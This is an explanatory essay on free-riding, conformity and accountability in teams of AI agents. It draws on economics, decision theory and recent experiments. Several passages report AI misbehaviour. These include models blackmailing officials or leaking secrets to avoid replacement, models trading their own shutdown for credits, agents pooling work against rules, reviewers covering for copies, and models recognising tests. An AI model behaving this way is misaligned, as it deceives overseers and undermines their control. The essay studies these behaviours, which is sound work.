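Shehata and Li describe the collapse as a bystander effect and as "cognitive loafing", but it is closer to conformity. These auditors supplied a wrong answer, whereas Ingham's assistants never told the volunteer how hard to pull. The experiment more closely resembles Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, in which people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had given it.

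The pattern across columns also fits conformity better than loafing. One auditor who endorsed no answer made almost no difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Accuracy dropped sharply with the declared consensus, then usually recovered somewhat as the number of auditors rose from two to five. A loafer should do less as the group grows, but the mix of auditors changed along with their number, so the recovery isn't a clean test of group size. The order of the names also mattered, although it doesn't change how much help is available. With two auditors and SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 was right 21% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 31% when it listed GPT first.

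The result for GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge text is harder to dismiss. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt merely said that one auditor would correct its mistakes, and it adopted the wrong number in only about 7% of those trials. This might be loafing, since the model seems to have left the job unfinished for somebody else to correct. But it happened in one of nine combinations, and Shehata and Li did not measure how much work the model did.

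Another model scored the written reasoning from 1 to 5 by how many of the three facts it cited. On SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4's average fell from 4.94 with no auditors to 3.40 with two. So it still cited much of the evidence in many cases where it gave the wrong answer. The drop could mean that it did less work, or only that it wrote less of it down. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored 1.07 with no auditors, although all its answers were right.

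### Experts whose advice gets averaged

Agents can also defer to teammates who know less than they do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise from organisational psychology, in which a crew stranded on the Moon ranks 15 items by their value for survival. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had on average 79% more error than the expert's. When the team was told who the expert was, its error was still 82% higher than the expert's. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is.

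In the transcripts, the agents were busy negotiating. In one, the expert explained that the portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in suits that control their temperature. A colleague acknowledged the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse (a correlation of 0.55 with the team's shortfall), while those that deferred more to the expert did better (−0.44).

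Pappu and colleagues also compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert. Averaging is enough to explain this. If a team gave every opinion equal weight, the expert's share of the decision would fall from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight, even if everyone worked equally hard. Averaging also protected teams from sabotage, because an agent told to push the worst possible ranking had little influence.

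These exercises used two older, inexpensive models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on five sets of exam-style questions. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that gets a question right whenever at least one member does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team scored 28%, compared with 47.5% for the ideal and 29% for its best single member. Four of the five teams were within two points of their best member. When the researchers told the teams which agent was strongest on each question, four of the five beat their best member. A principal wouldn't normally have that information, but the result shows that agents can sometimes use expertise when somebody identifies it.

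### When more agents help

Diligent agents would add less and less to most teams anyway, because few tasks divide completely. Mieczkowski and colleagues use a formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. With five workers, the limit is about 3.6 times if 90% of the job can run in parallel and only 1.2 times if 20% can. In their tests on programming tasks with one to five agents, teams gained most on the tasks that divided most easily and almost nothing on those whose steps depended on one another. Even on the easiest tasks to divide, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it.

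Counting tokens doesn't settle whether agents are slacking. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the total rose throughout. Someone looking only at teams of up to about eight might conclude that agents do less when they have more colleagues.

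A team in which no agent shirks could produce the same curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 640,000 tokens of work, divided equally among the agents, and that each agent also spends 10,000 tokens on messages with every colleague. An agent working alone uses 640,000 tokens. In a team of 8, each agent uses 80,000 for work and 70,000 for messages, or 150,000 in all. In a team of 32, each uses 20,000 for work and 310,000 for messages, or 330,000 in all. Token use per agent is lowest in a team of 8, even though nobody shirks, so an experiment on shirking has to keep each agent's assignment the same.

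*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The journal version appeared in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to split into parts, to 70% worse on planning a sequence of steps in a game. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams whose members worked independently multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a central agent checked the work.

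Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget to make the comparison fair. Each member of a team of four therefore had about a quarter of the budget of an agent working alone, and some of the tasks needed many tool calls. Each agent's effort fell as the team grew, but only because the experimenters had limited how much computing it could use.

The 45% rule has not held up well in customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) compared single agents with three-agent teams in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The rule predicted that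 a team would help in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower.

Some of these failures would look like shirking to a principal who saw only the results. Yang and Shi counted 268 conversations out of 1,950 in which the team failed through inaction, compared with 126 for the single agents. But the orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of its colleague's tools, and the database agent refused or sent back 41% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. About three-quarters of the team's average loss came from conversations in which it used up its token budget, which was several times what a single agent normally needed. These agents used too many tokens on coordination, whereas shirking agents would have saved effort. Yang and Shi tested only this team design, so a different one might do better.

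Results are more encouraging when the task is large and the budget grows with the team. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild existing programs from scratch within six hours. The agents had no orchestrator, and each chose its own tasks and announced them to the rest. Across five very large programs, the average share of tests passed rose as follows:

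| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per added agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 0.24 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 0.02 |

On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues tested teams of up to 1,024 agents. The pass rate was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The first 127 extra agents added about 0.13 percentage points each, and the next 896 added less than 0.005 each. This decline could happen without any agent reducing its effort, because the easy features come first, the remaining tests are harder, and more agents have to merge their changes into the same program. The logs also show some behaviour that a free-rider would avoid. In a team of 32, after several agents had approved a colleague's contribution, another agent found a counterexample, and the contribution's author fixed the fault.

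On some tasks, adding agents lowers the team's total performance as well as each agent's contribution. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on logic problems fell by 27.45% when a team of Llama-3.1-70B agents grew from one to eight. It attributes the fall to repeated information and conflicting lines of reasoning, both of which are coordination failures.

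### What a direct test of loafing would need

None of these studies shows that an AI agent tries less hard because it has more teammates. They mostly measured the team's result, and where they came closer to measuring effort, something else changed with team size. Malenfant counted a costly action, the query, in groups of different sizes, but a larger group also made it riskier to rely on everyone else.

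The closest thing to a direct test is a simulation of the seizure experiment. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put 26 AI agents into groups of two, three and six and recorded how many took responsibility for helping. With one agent design, nearly all took responsibility regardless of group size. With another, the share fell from 100% in groups of two to 62% in groups of three and 38% in groups of six, much as it does in people. But the agents were built to imitate people, and descriptions of the experiment may appear many times in a model's training data. The study also recorded only whether an agent helped at all, which is weak evidence of how carefully it would check a contract.

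A proper test would give an agent the same assignment, instructions and token limit every time, and change only what it is told about its teammates. The prompt might say that it is working alone, with one other agent, or with nine others. As in Ingham's experiment, the agent would actually be working alone every time. It would receive no messages from teammates, so it would have nobody to coordinate with and no wrong answer to copy. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) already uses part of this design, measuring one model at a time alongside a scripted teammate.

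The experimenter would then record the tokens the agent used for reasoning, the files it opened and the checks it ran. An agent might also use fewer tokens because it is more efficient, so the material should contain planted errors that only a careful check would reveal. If the agent ran fewer checks and missed more errors as its imaginary team grew, it would be loafing.

Two variations would help to explain such a result. The first is to tell the agent that the principal will see each agent's work separately, a change that stopped people from loafing. The second is to give the imaginary teammates different assignments. If the agent did less only when its teammates had the same assignment, it might be sensibly avoiding repetition.

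Such a test would need only about 80 independent runs for each of two team sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average that Karau and Williams found in people. Nobody seems to have published such a test of language models.

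## Does the theory still apply when the agents are copies of one model?

The theory of moral hazard in teams assumes that workers have no common owner, have interests of their own, would rather not exert effort, can't be observed to see how hard they work, and make decisions independently. These assumptions fit two men loading a truck, but it isn't obvious that any of them hold for ten copies of one model that run on the same trained weights for one firm.

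### One owner

Alchian and Demsetz held that a team had an organisational problem only if its inputs belonged to more than one person. They set aside the case in which one person owns everything, noting that slavery is prohibited. A firm that runs ten AI agents is close to the case they excluded. It keeps the whole output, pays for all the computing and owes the agents nothing. Holmström's theorem is about dividing a fee, so it doesn't apply here.

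But owning workers doesn't make them work hard. Slave owners employed overseers because the people they enslaved still felt their own fatigue and had good reason to do as little as they safely could. A truck's owner needs no overseer for the engine because an engine has no interests. Likewise, having a single owner rules out shirking by AI agents only if the agents have no interests of their own.

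Many principals rent their agents from a developer that owns the model's weights. A developer that charges by the token earns more when the agents do unnecessary work, and one that charges a flat fee saves money when they do less. This is ordinary moral hazard between the developer and the principal, and it can arise even if the agents have no goals of their own.

### Interests of their own

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that teams of AI agents pose a principal-agent problem because the agents hold private information and may have goals that conflict with the principal's. The principal can be a person or an orchestrator. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulations in which models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

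Rauba and colleagues also restate AI safety concepts in economic terms. They class a model that is already secretly working against its principal as a case of moral hazard, and one that hides its aims until it has more freedom as a case of *adverse selection*. In adverse selection, an agent conceals what kind of agent it is before the principal commits to it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes nearly the opposite view in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. He writes that inside such a firm "There is no principal-agent problem", because no employee pursues anything except the company's profit. In a footnote, he adds that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Patel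 is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", software emulations of human brains that can be copied. Employers usually copy whole teams together, and most copies exist only for one short task. Hanson thinks that copies of one person would have stronger reasons to cooperate than members of a family. But he expects employers to be wary of this, since a clan of copies might favour its own members over outsiders who suit the job better. A critic on the economics website Econlib objects that robot-like ems would have no reason to form clans, because they would belong to their human owners' teams.

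Part of this disagreement is about whether the copies share a goal. Copies with identical weights can still have different aims if their goal refers to whoever holds it. If the goal is "maximise my score", each copy tries to raise a different score, just as two copies of a man who wants to be rich would each want the money for himself. Copies form a team without conflict, in Marschak and Radner's sense, only if their goal is the same whichever copy holds it, such as a particular town having a hospital.

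Copies that agree with one another may still disagree with the principal. Rauba and colleagues' evidence concerns this conflict with the principal, since the models in their simulations worked against people and not against their own copies. The evidence is a reason to worry about what a team of copies will do to its principal, but we can learn little from it about free-riding within the team. Patel's footnote also places the conflict between the copies and the principal.

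Copies of one model do not automatically cooperate. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, ten o3 agents were instructed to pursue a common goal, but they withheld information from one another that they would have lost nothing by sharing.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) measured how much weight a model gives to its copies' earnings. Perrault and Wilder told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform, and that it had to earn credits to cover its running costs or be shut down. The model then chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. The researchers varied how they described the other agent.

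OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave credits for another agent the same weight as credits for itself if the prompt called that agent its "continuation" or its "fork", both of which shared its whole context up to that point. It also gave equal weight to credits for a different model with similar goals, but less to credits for other agents. Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would gain 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. It also tended to let a continuation be shut down in exchange for 100 extra credits for itself. Sol thus acted as if it and its continuation shared one account, and as if it mattered little which of them survived to use it.

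Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every other agent's credits as highly as its own, regardless of that agent's weights. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Being a copy therefore made little difference to Fable in the basic version of the experiment. Perrault and Wilder emphasise that current models don't have firm dispositions in this area and that a change of framing can alter their behaviour dramatically. A principal shouldn't assume that either pattern will appear in ordinary work.

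### Costly effort and hidden effort

An AI agent has a private cost of effort only if something in its training or instructions creates one. Perrault and Wilder found a hint that preferences between tasks may be another source. Sol gave up some credits to do rote data annotation instead of more open-ended work such as tutoring, and summaries of its reasoning described annotation as easier or more reliable. Fable preferred a varied mix of tasks. The setting was obviously fictional, but if such preferences carry over to real work, agents might take less care with the parts they like less, and copies would tend to neglect the same parts.

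Effort remains hard to see, because copying the weights doesn't copy the context. Rauba and colleagues list three obstacles for a principal:

- each agent has read material that the principal hasn't;
- nobody can work out from a model's weights how it will behave;
- an agent's explanation of a decision may not match the reasoning behind it.

Reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. If ten subagents each fill a context window as large as the orchestrator's, the orchestrator can hold at most a tenth of that material at once. A person may take longer to check the work than to do it. Rauba and colleagues expect this to remain true as technology improves, because there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no time or resources. Still, agents' messages and tool calls usually leave a record that the principal can sample later. Much of their effort is therefore hard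 to observe but not invisible, as Alchian and Demsetz assumed of a loader's effort.

Rauba and colleagues propose designing better incentives, such as a bonus for a gold miner who makes a large find. The bonus works because the miner wants the money. They expect AI agents to respond to incentives too, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model trained with rewards need not seek rewards afterwards. In Malenfant's game, Fable 5 regularly chose the action that it knew would give it a lower payoff.

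### When the others choose as you do

Copying has its most unusual effect on the premise of independent choice. In the running example, each of ten partners with equal shares works at an effort e of only 0.1. Suppose now that the partners are copies, and that a fraction r of any change in one copy's effort also appears in the effort of each of the others. If one copy works one unit harder, total output rises by 1 + r(n − 1) units, and its own share rises by an nth of that. It therefore stops at

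e = (1 + r(n − 1)) / n.

The table shows this effort for teams of three sizes.

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 1 |

As the team grows, effort falls towards r instead of towards zero, so even a weak connection between the copies matters a lot in a large team. A hundred independent partners achieve only 2% of the best possible surplus, while a hundred copies with r at 0.1 achieve 21%.

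Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. The copies run separately, so one copy's choice doesn't affect what another does. Their choices match only because the same weights produce them. Suppose ten copies always choose alike, and each is deciding whether to work at an effort level of 1 or 0.1.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Working at 0.1 instead of 1 saves a copy 0.495 in effort and lowers its share of output by 0.09. It gains 0.405 whatever the other nine do, so it should slack. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent considers what it should expect to happen if it makes each choice. A copy should expect the other nine to choose as it does. Its expected payoff, net of effort, is then 0.5 if it works at 1 and 0.095 if it works at 0.1, so it should work at 1.

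The dispute is usually about Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box, because players who do so tend to find the million, while causal reasoning favours taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

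David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players are alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis thought the best way to predict a person's choice would be to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch. Even a poor replica can be good enough, because with Newcomb's usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, evidential reasoning favours leaving the $1,000 once the replica's choice matches the player's more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis nevertheless sided with the causal theorists. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged the claim that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends the claim.

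Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe in two matching halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wants to kill a bird in that half, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done.

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) reached a similar conclusion without assuming exact doubles. He argued that good reasoners who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best if everybody gave it. He called this *superrationality*. Superrational agents can follow the same policy and still act differently. In one of his puzzles, twenty rational thinkers each receive a letter offering a huge prize to anyone who is the only one to reply. If they all reply,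 or all stay silent, nobody wins. The best common policy is for each to reply with a probability of 1/20, which produces exactly one reply 38% of the time.

A principal doesn't have to settle this argument, but it helps to know which side a particular model takes.

### Copies playing against copies

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, as a score from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100%. Each rate comes from ten decisions.

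The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. They seldom appealed to the good of both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium that fits much of this behaviour. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that each of the other agents will make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the agents choose the best strategy they could all share. In the running example, b has exactly the same role as r. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Kundu and colleagues tested, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above 1/2.

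Even very similar copies are less likely to all act alike in a larger group. If a project needs all ten copies to change together, and each of the other nine independently follows the first with a probability of 0.9, all nine follow only 39% of the time. The models also cooperated less when the game had more than two players.

More worryingly, the source of the similarity score made little difference to the models' behavior. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the prompt said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score contains no information about how the other agent will choose, so anyone could use a made-up number to get an agent to cooperate.

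Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested real copies of thirteen models. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model, and the copies then played a single round without communicating. On their scale, the best joint result scores 1 and the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium scores 0. Across seven kinds of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to it in four but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

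These scores partly overstate the models' insight into playing against copies. In some of the games, two players can beat the worst equilibrium just by settling on a better one, which doesn't require that insight. The prisoner's dilemma is a stricter test because mutual defection is its only equilibrium. Every model was also told that it faced a copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much that information helped. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the eleven smaller open models in games with four to six agents, and most scores were below zero when each agent had three options.

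Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied whether the agents knew they faced copies. Four copies of a model played 20 rounds of a public goods game, with 10 points each per round. The prompt told them in half of the games that they were playing against themselves, and in the other half that they were playing against other AI agents. With instructions to put collective welfare first, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told it faced copies. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave more and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o's behaviour didn't change significantly. Knowing that the others are copies can therefore increase or decrease cooperation, at least among the models of 2025.

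Similar models may also do better together for reasons unrelated to their willingness to cooperate. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across all 276 pairings of 23 models (including each model with itself), cooperation increases with the similarity of the two models' internal representations. But in one of its games, a player guesses a word from its partner's hint, and two models that associate the same words will succeed at this even if both are selfish.

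Perrault and Wilder tried to elicit superrational reasoning in one version of their experiment by telling the model that they would simulate the scenario many times and judge the model by the average credits it earned. A model that expects to meet its own copies can raise that average by being generous to them. But Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became less generous and mostly took what they could get in the current round. Only Fable began to value its copies' credits above those of other agents. The value of r therefore depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the situation, so a principal can't infer it from the agents' shared weights.

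### Habits that every copy shares

A careless worker stands out when workers differ, but all copies of a model share its bad habits. If a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time, two independent reviewers will both miss it 1% of the time. Two copies that always miss the same errors will both miss it 10% of the time, so the second review catches nothing the first one missed. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.85, as the Qwen copies' answers did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's test, both would miss it almost 9% of the time.

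Comparing the copies won't reveal a habit they all share. A comparison of two salesmen's results removes the effect of shared luck, but also of anything else they have in common. If ten copies each skip three checks out of ten, each performs as well as the average. The principal needs an outside benchmark, such as planted errors, a different model or a check of his own. Replacing the worst performer with another copy doesn't help either, because the new copy has the same habit.

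### Reviewers who side with the worker

Jean Tirole analysed a related problem in 1986, in a model of a firm with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker could meet the principal's expectations with little effort. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If disclosing it would cost the worker 5, the worker will pay up to 5 for silence. The principal must therefore offer the supervisor at least 5 for the evidence, which makes supervision less valuable.

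A reviewer might protect a copy of itself without being bribed. Suppose a reported worker loses 5 units, and the reviewer counts each of those units as w units of its own. The reviewer will then report the worker only for a reward above 5w. If w is 1, the principal has to pay 5, just as if the worker could bribe the reviewer, but there would be no bribe for an auditor to find. Sol valued its continuation's credits one-for-one with its own, which would put w at 1, but choices about imaginary credits are weak evidence of how it would review a colleague's work.

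Agents that care about one another's results are less likely to free-ride but more likely to cover for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation but pooled their work against the rules. Some risked their own tasks for the group, which is the opposite of free-riding.

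Perrault and Wilder warn that such behaviour can have several causes. The agents may care about the group for its own sake, their goals may happen to coincide, or they may find it easy to guess what a near-duplicate will do. An agent that cares about the group would keep helping a copy even if their rewards were opposed, but one that helps only because their goals coincide would stop. A principal could use opposed rewards to stop a reviewer of this second kind from helping the worker it reviews.

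The more obvious precaution is to use a reviewer from another model family, much as Hanson expects employers to avoid relying too heavily on one clan. This should at least make shared blind spots less common, but it may not prevent favouritism, because Fable was nearly as generous to agents with different weights as to its own copies.

### Repeating the day without one worker

A principal can often measure what one AI agent added by repeating a step of the work without it, whereas an employer can't repeat the same day without one of his loaders. The principal saves the files, instructions and messages at the start of the step, then runs it again without the agent or with another in its place. Comparing the runs gives a direct estimate of the agent's difference reward. Malenfant's CREDIT method did this within a game.

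Removing an agent measures its contribution but not its effort. In the crate example, where inputs of 3 and 4 produce 12, output drops to zero without either man, however hard he was working. To find out whether the first man was holding back, the principal should replace him with someone who works harder. A replacement who put in 4 would raise output to 16. For an AI agent, the replacement can be a copy told to run every check. If the result improves, the original left useful work undone.

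Language model output is partly random, so one rerun is weak evidence. If a reviewer raises a team's success rate from 70% to 80%, the principal needs about 290 runs with the reviewer and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reviewer raises the rate from 40% to 80%, about 23 of each are enough. It would be impractical to repeat a project like the six-billion-token proof of Fermat's Last Theorem hundreds of times, but repeating one review from a saved state would take very little compute.

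Some work can't be rerun because its effects can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that a rerun is a test. In Perrault and Wilder's basic set-up, 19% of GLM's responses mentioned that the situation might be artificial, compared with 4% of Fable's and almost none of Sol's. Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, only 46% of GLM's responses mentioned it, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

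Shared habits are an advantage here because testing one copy reveals a good deal about all the copies with similar instructions, whereas watching one loader reveals little about his partner. If a copy misses 30 of 100 planted errors, the rest probably miss about as many, and a prompt change that fixes the problem in one copy is likely to fix it in the others.

### How much difference a prompt makes

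An orchestrator's subagents share weights but usually differ in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents would be exact copies only if they had the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. In the running example, if different prompts reduced r from 1 to 0.5, ten self-interested copies would cut their effort from 1 to 0.55.

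Separate contexts also seem to weaken a model's concern for its copies. Sol valued a copy's credits less when the copy had a different history, but it fully valued the credits of a different model with similar goals. At least for Sol, sharing a goal in the prompt mattered more than sharing weights.

Copies on a team sometimes need to take different roles. When Sinishaw and colleagues had copies play games that rewarded choosing different actions, several of the smaller models did almost as badly as possible because both copies reasoned their way to the same choice. An orchestrator can prevent this by assigning each agent a role, so the team doesn't have to rely on chance as Hofstadter's twenty thinkers did.

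A role can also give an agent a separate interest. If an orchestrator tells one subagent that only its own section counts and another that the whole report must be right, the two copies of the same model have different reasons to check each other's work.

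## When a team of AI agents fails, who can be held to account?

When a team of AI agents delivers a report with a serious error, the principal may want to know which agent caused the error, whether penalising that agent would prevent another one, and which person or firm must answer for the damage. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A firm may owe a client compensation even if it never learns which agent caused the error, or it may identify the agent and gain nothing by penalising it.

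### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of AI agents and had people mark the agent and the step responsible. Their test, Who&When, counts a step as a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned failure into success. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) puts this in symbols. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let τ be the actual run, and let τ(i,t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The error is decisive when

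Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

When a run contains several decisive errors, the convention is to treat the earliest as the cause. The human annotators were unsure in 15% to 30% of cases.

In the original tests, language models read the logs and tried to name the culprit, but did poorly. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* did better by first turning the log into a graph of causes. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Who&When also makes the task harder by recording what the agents wrote but not what they had read. Their own test, TraceElephant, has full records of 220 failures and lets a judge rerun the system from a suspected step.

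| Test and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, with a graph of causes | about 77% | 29.3% for hand-built teams, 52.0% for automatically generated ones |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full records helped much more than reruns, which helped the judges find the right step in only six more of the 220 failures. The TraceElephant judges were also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, their accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

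AI judges seem to do better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) describes a judge that investigates failures by running code and tests. The best version of this judge agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another (a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Weaker judges tended to blame a defect in the task rather than the agent.

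Newer tests are also much larger. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a fault. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but an inserted fault may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own.

Often the fault may not lie with any particular agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 runs into 14 types. Problems of system design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the history of a conversation, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% and poor checking for 23.5%. Whoever set up the team is usually the person to ask about a design problem.

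### Why a complete log doesn't settle the cause

Suppose a research agent invents a figure, an analyst builds a forecast on it, and a reviewer whose job is to check figures approves the report. The principal has the full log. The report would have been sound if the research agent had looked up the figure, the analyst had questioned it, or the reviewer had checked it.

Under Who&When's rule, the research agent is at fault because its error came first. Under TraceElephant's rule, the reviewer is at fault because the team could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the error. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes rerunning each step many times and assigning blame to the latest step at which a fresh attempt would still change the result. That step is the reviewer's if a second review would often catch the error. If every copy of the reviewer would miss it, an earlier step is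 at fault. These verdicts all fit the log but differ on what each agent should have done.

In one of Shah's test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Both went wrong in the failed run. Redoing either step while leaving the other wrong lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 between them. But redoing both lowers the chance only to 9%, a drop of 91 points.

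Shapley credit resolves this by averaging each step's effect over the two orders in which the principal could redo the steps. A step accounts for 70 points if it is redone first (from 100% to 30%) and 21 points if it is redone second (from 30% to 9%). Each step therefore gets 45.5 points, and together they account for the full 91-point drop. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps. So far, Shah has tested it only on artificial cases with a planted cause.

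The definition of a decisive error does not work when either of two errors would be enough to make the report fail. If two subagents each put a fatal mistake in a different section, correcting one mistake still leaves a failed report. Neither mistake is then decisive, so by this definition the failure has no cause.

A team may also fail without any agent making a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two workers that start from the same files and make changes that are each valid but conflict when somebody merges them. Anyone who read the workers' logs would find competent work in each.

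Experts disagree about real failures too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, and the two blamed different steps.

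In and colleagues conclude that AI judges have scored badly because the tests accept only one answer. When they ranked each step by how often a model identified it as the cause of the failure, the rankings matched the experts' votes much better than chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for hand-built teams and 0.79 for generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Their finding is a fair defence of the models, and such a ranking would help a developer decide what to fix first. But the ranking doesn't help a principal who wants to penalise one agent, since the experts often wouldn't agree on which.

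Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that only rerunning the agents from a saved state, changing only the suspected cause, can show whether it caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Poor checking, for instance, is also common in runs that succeed, so finding it in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure.

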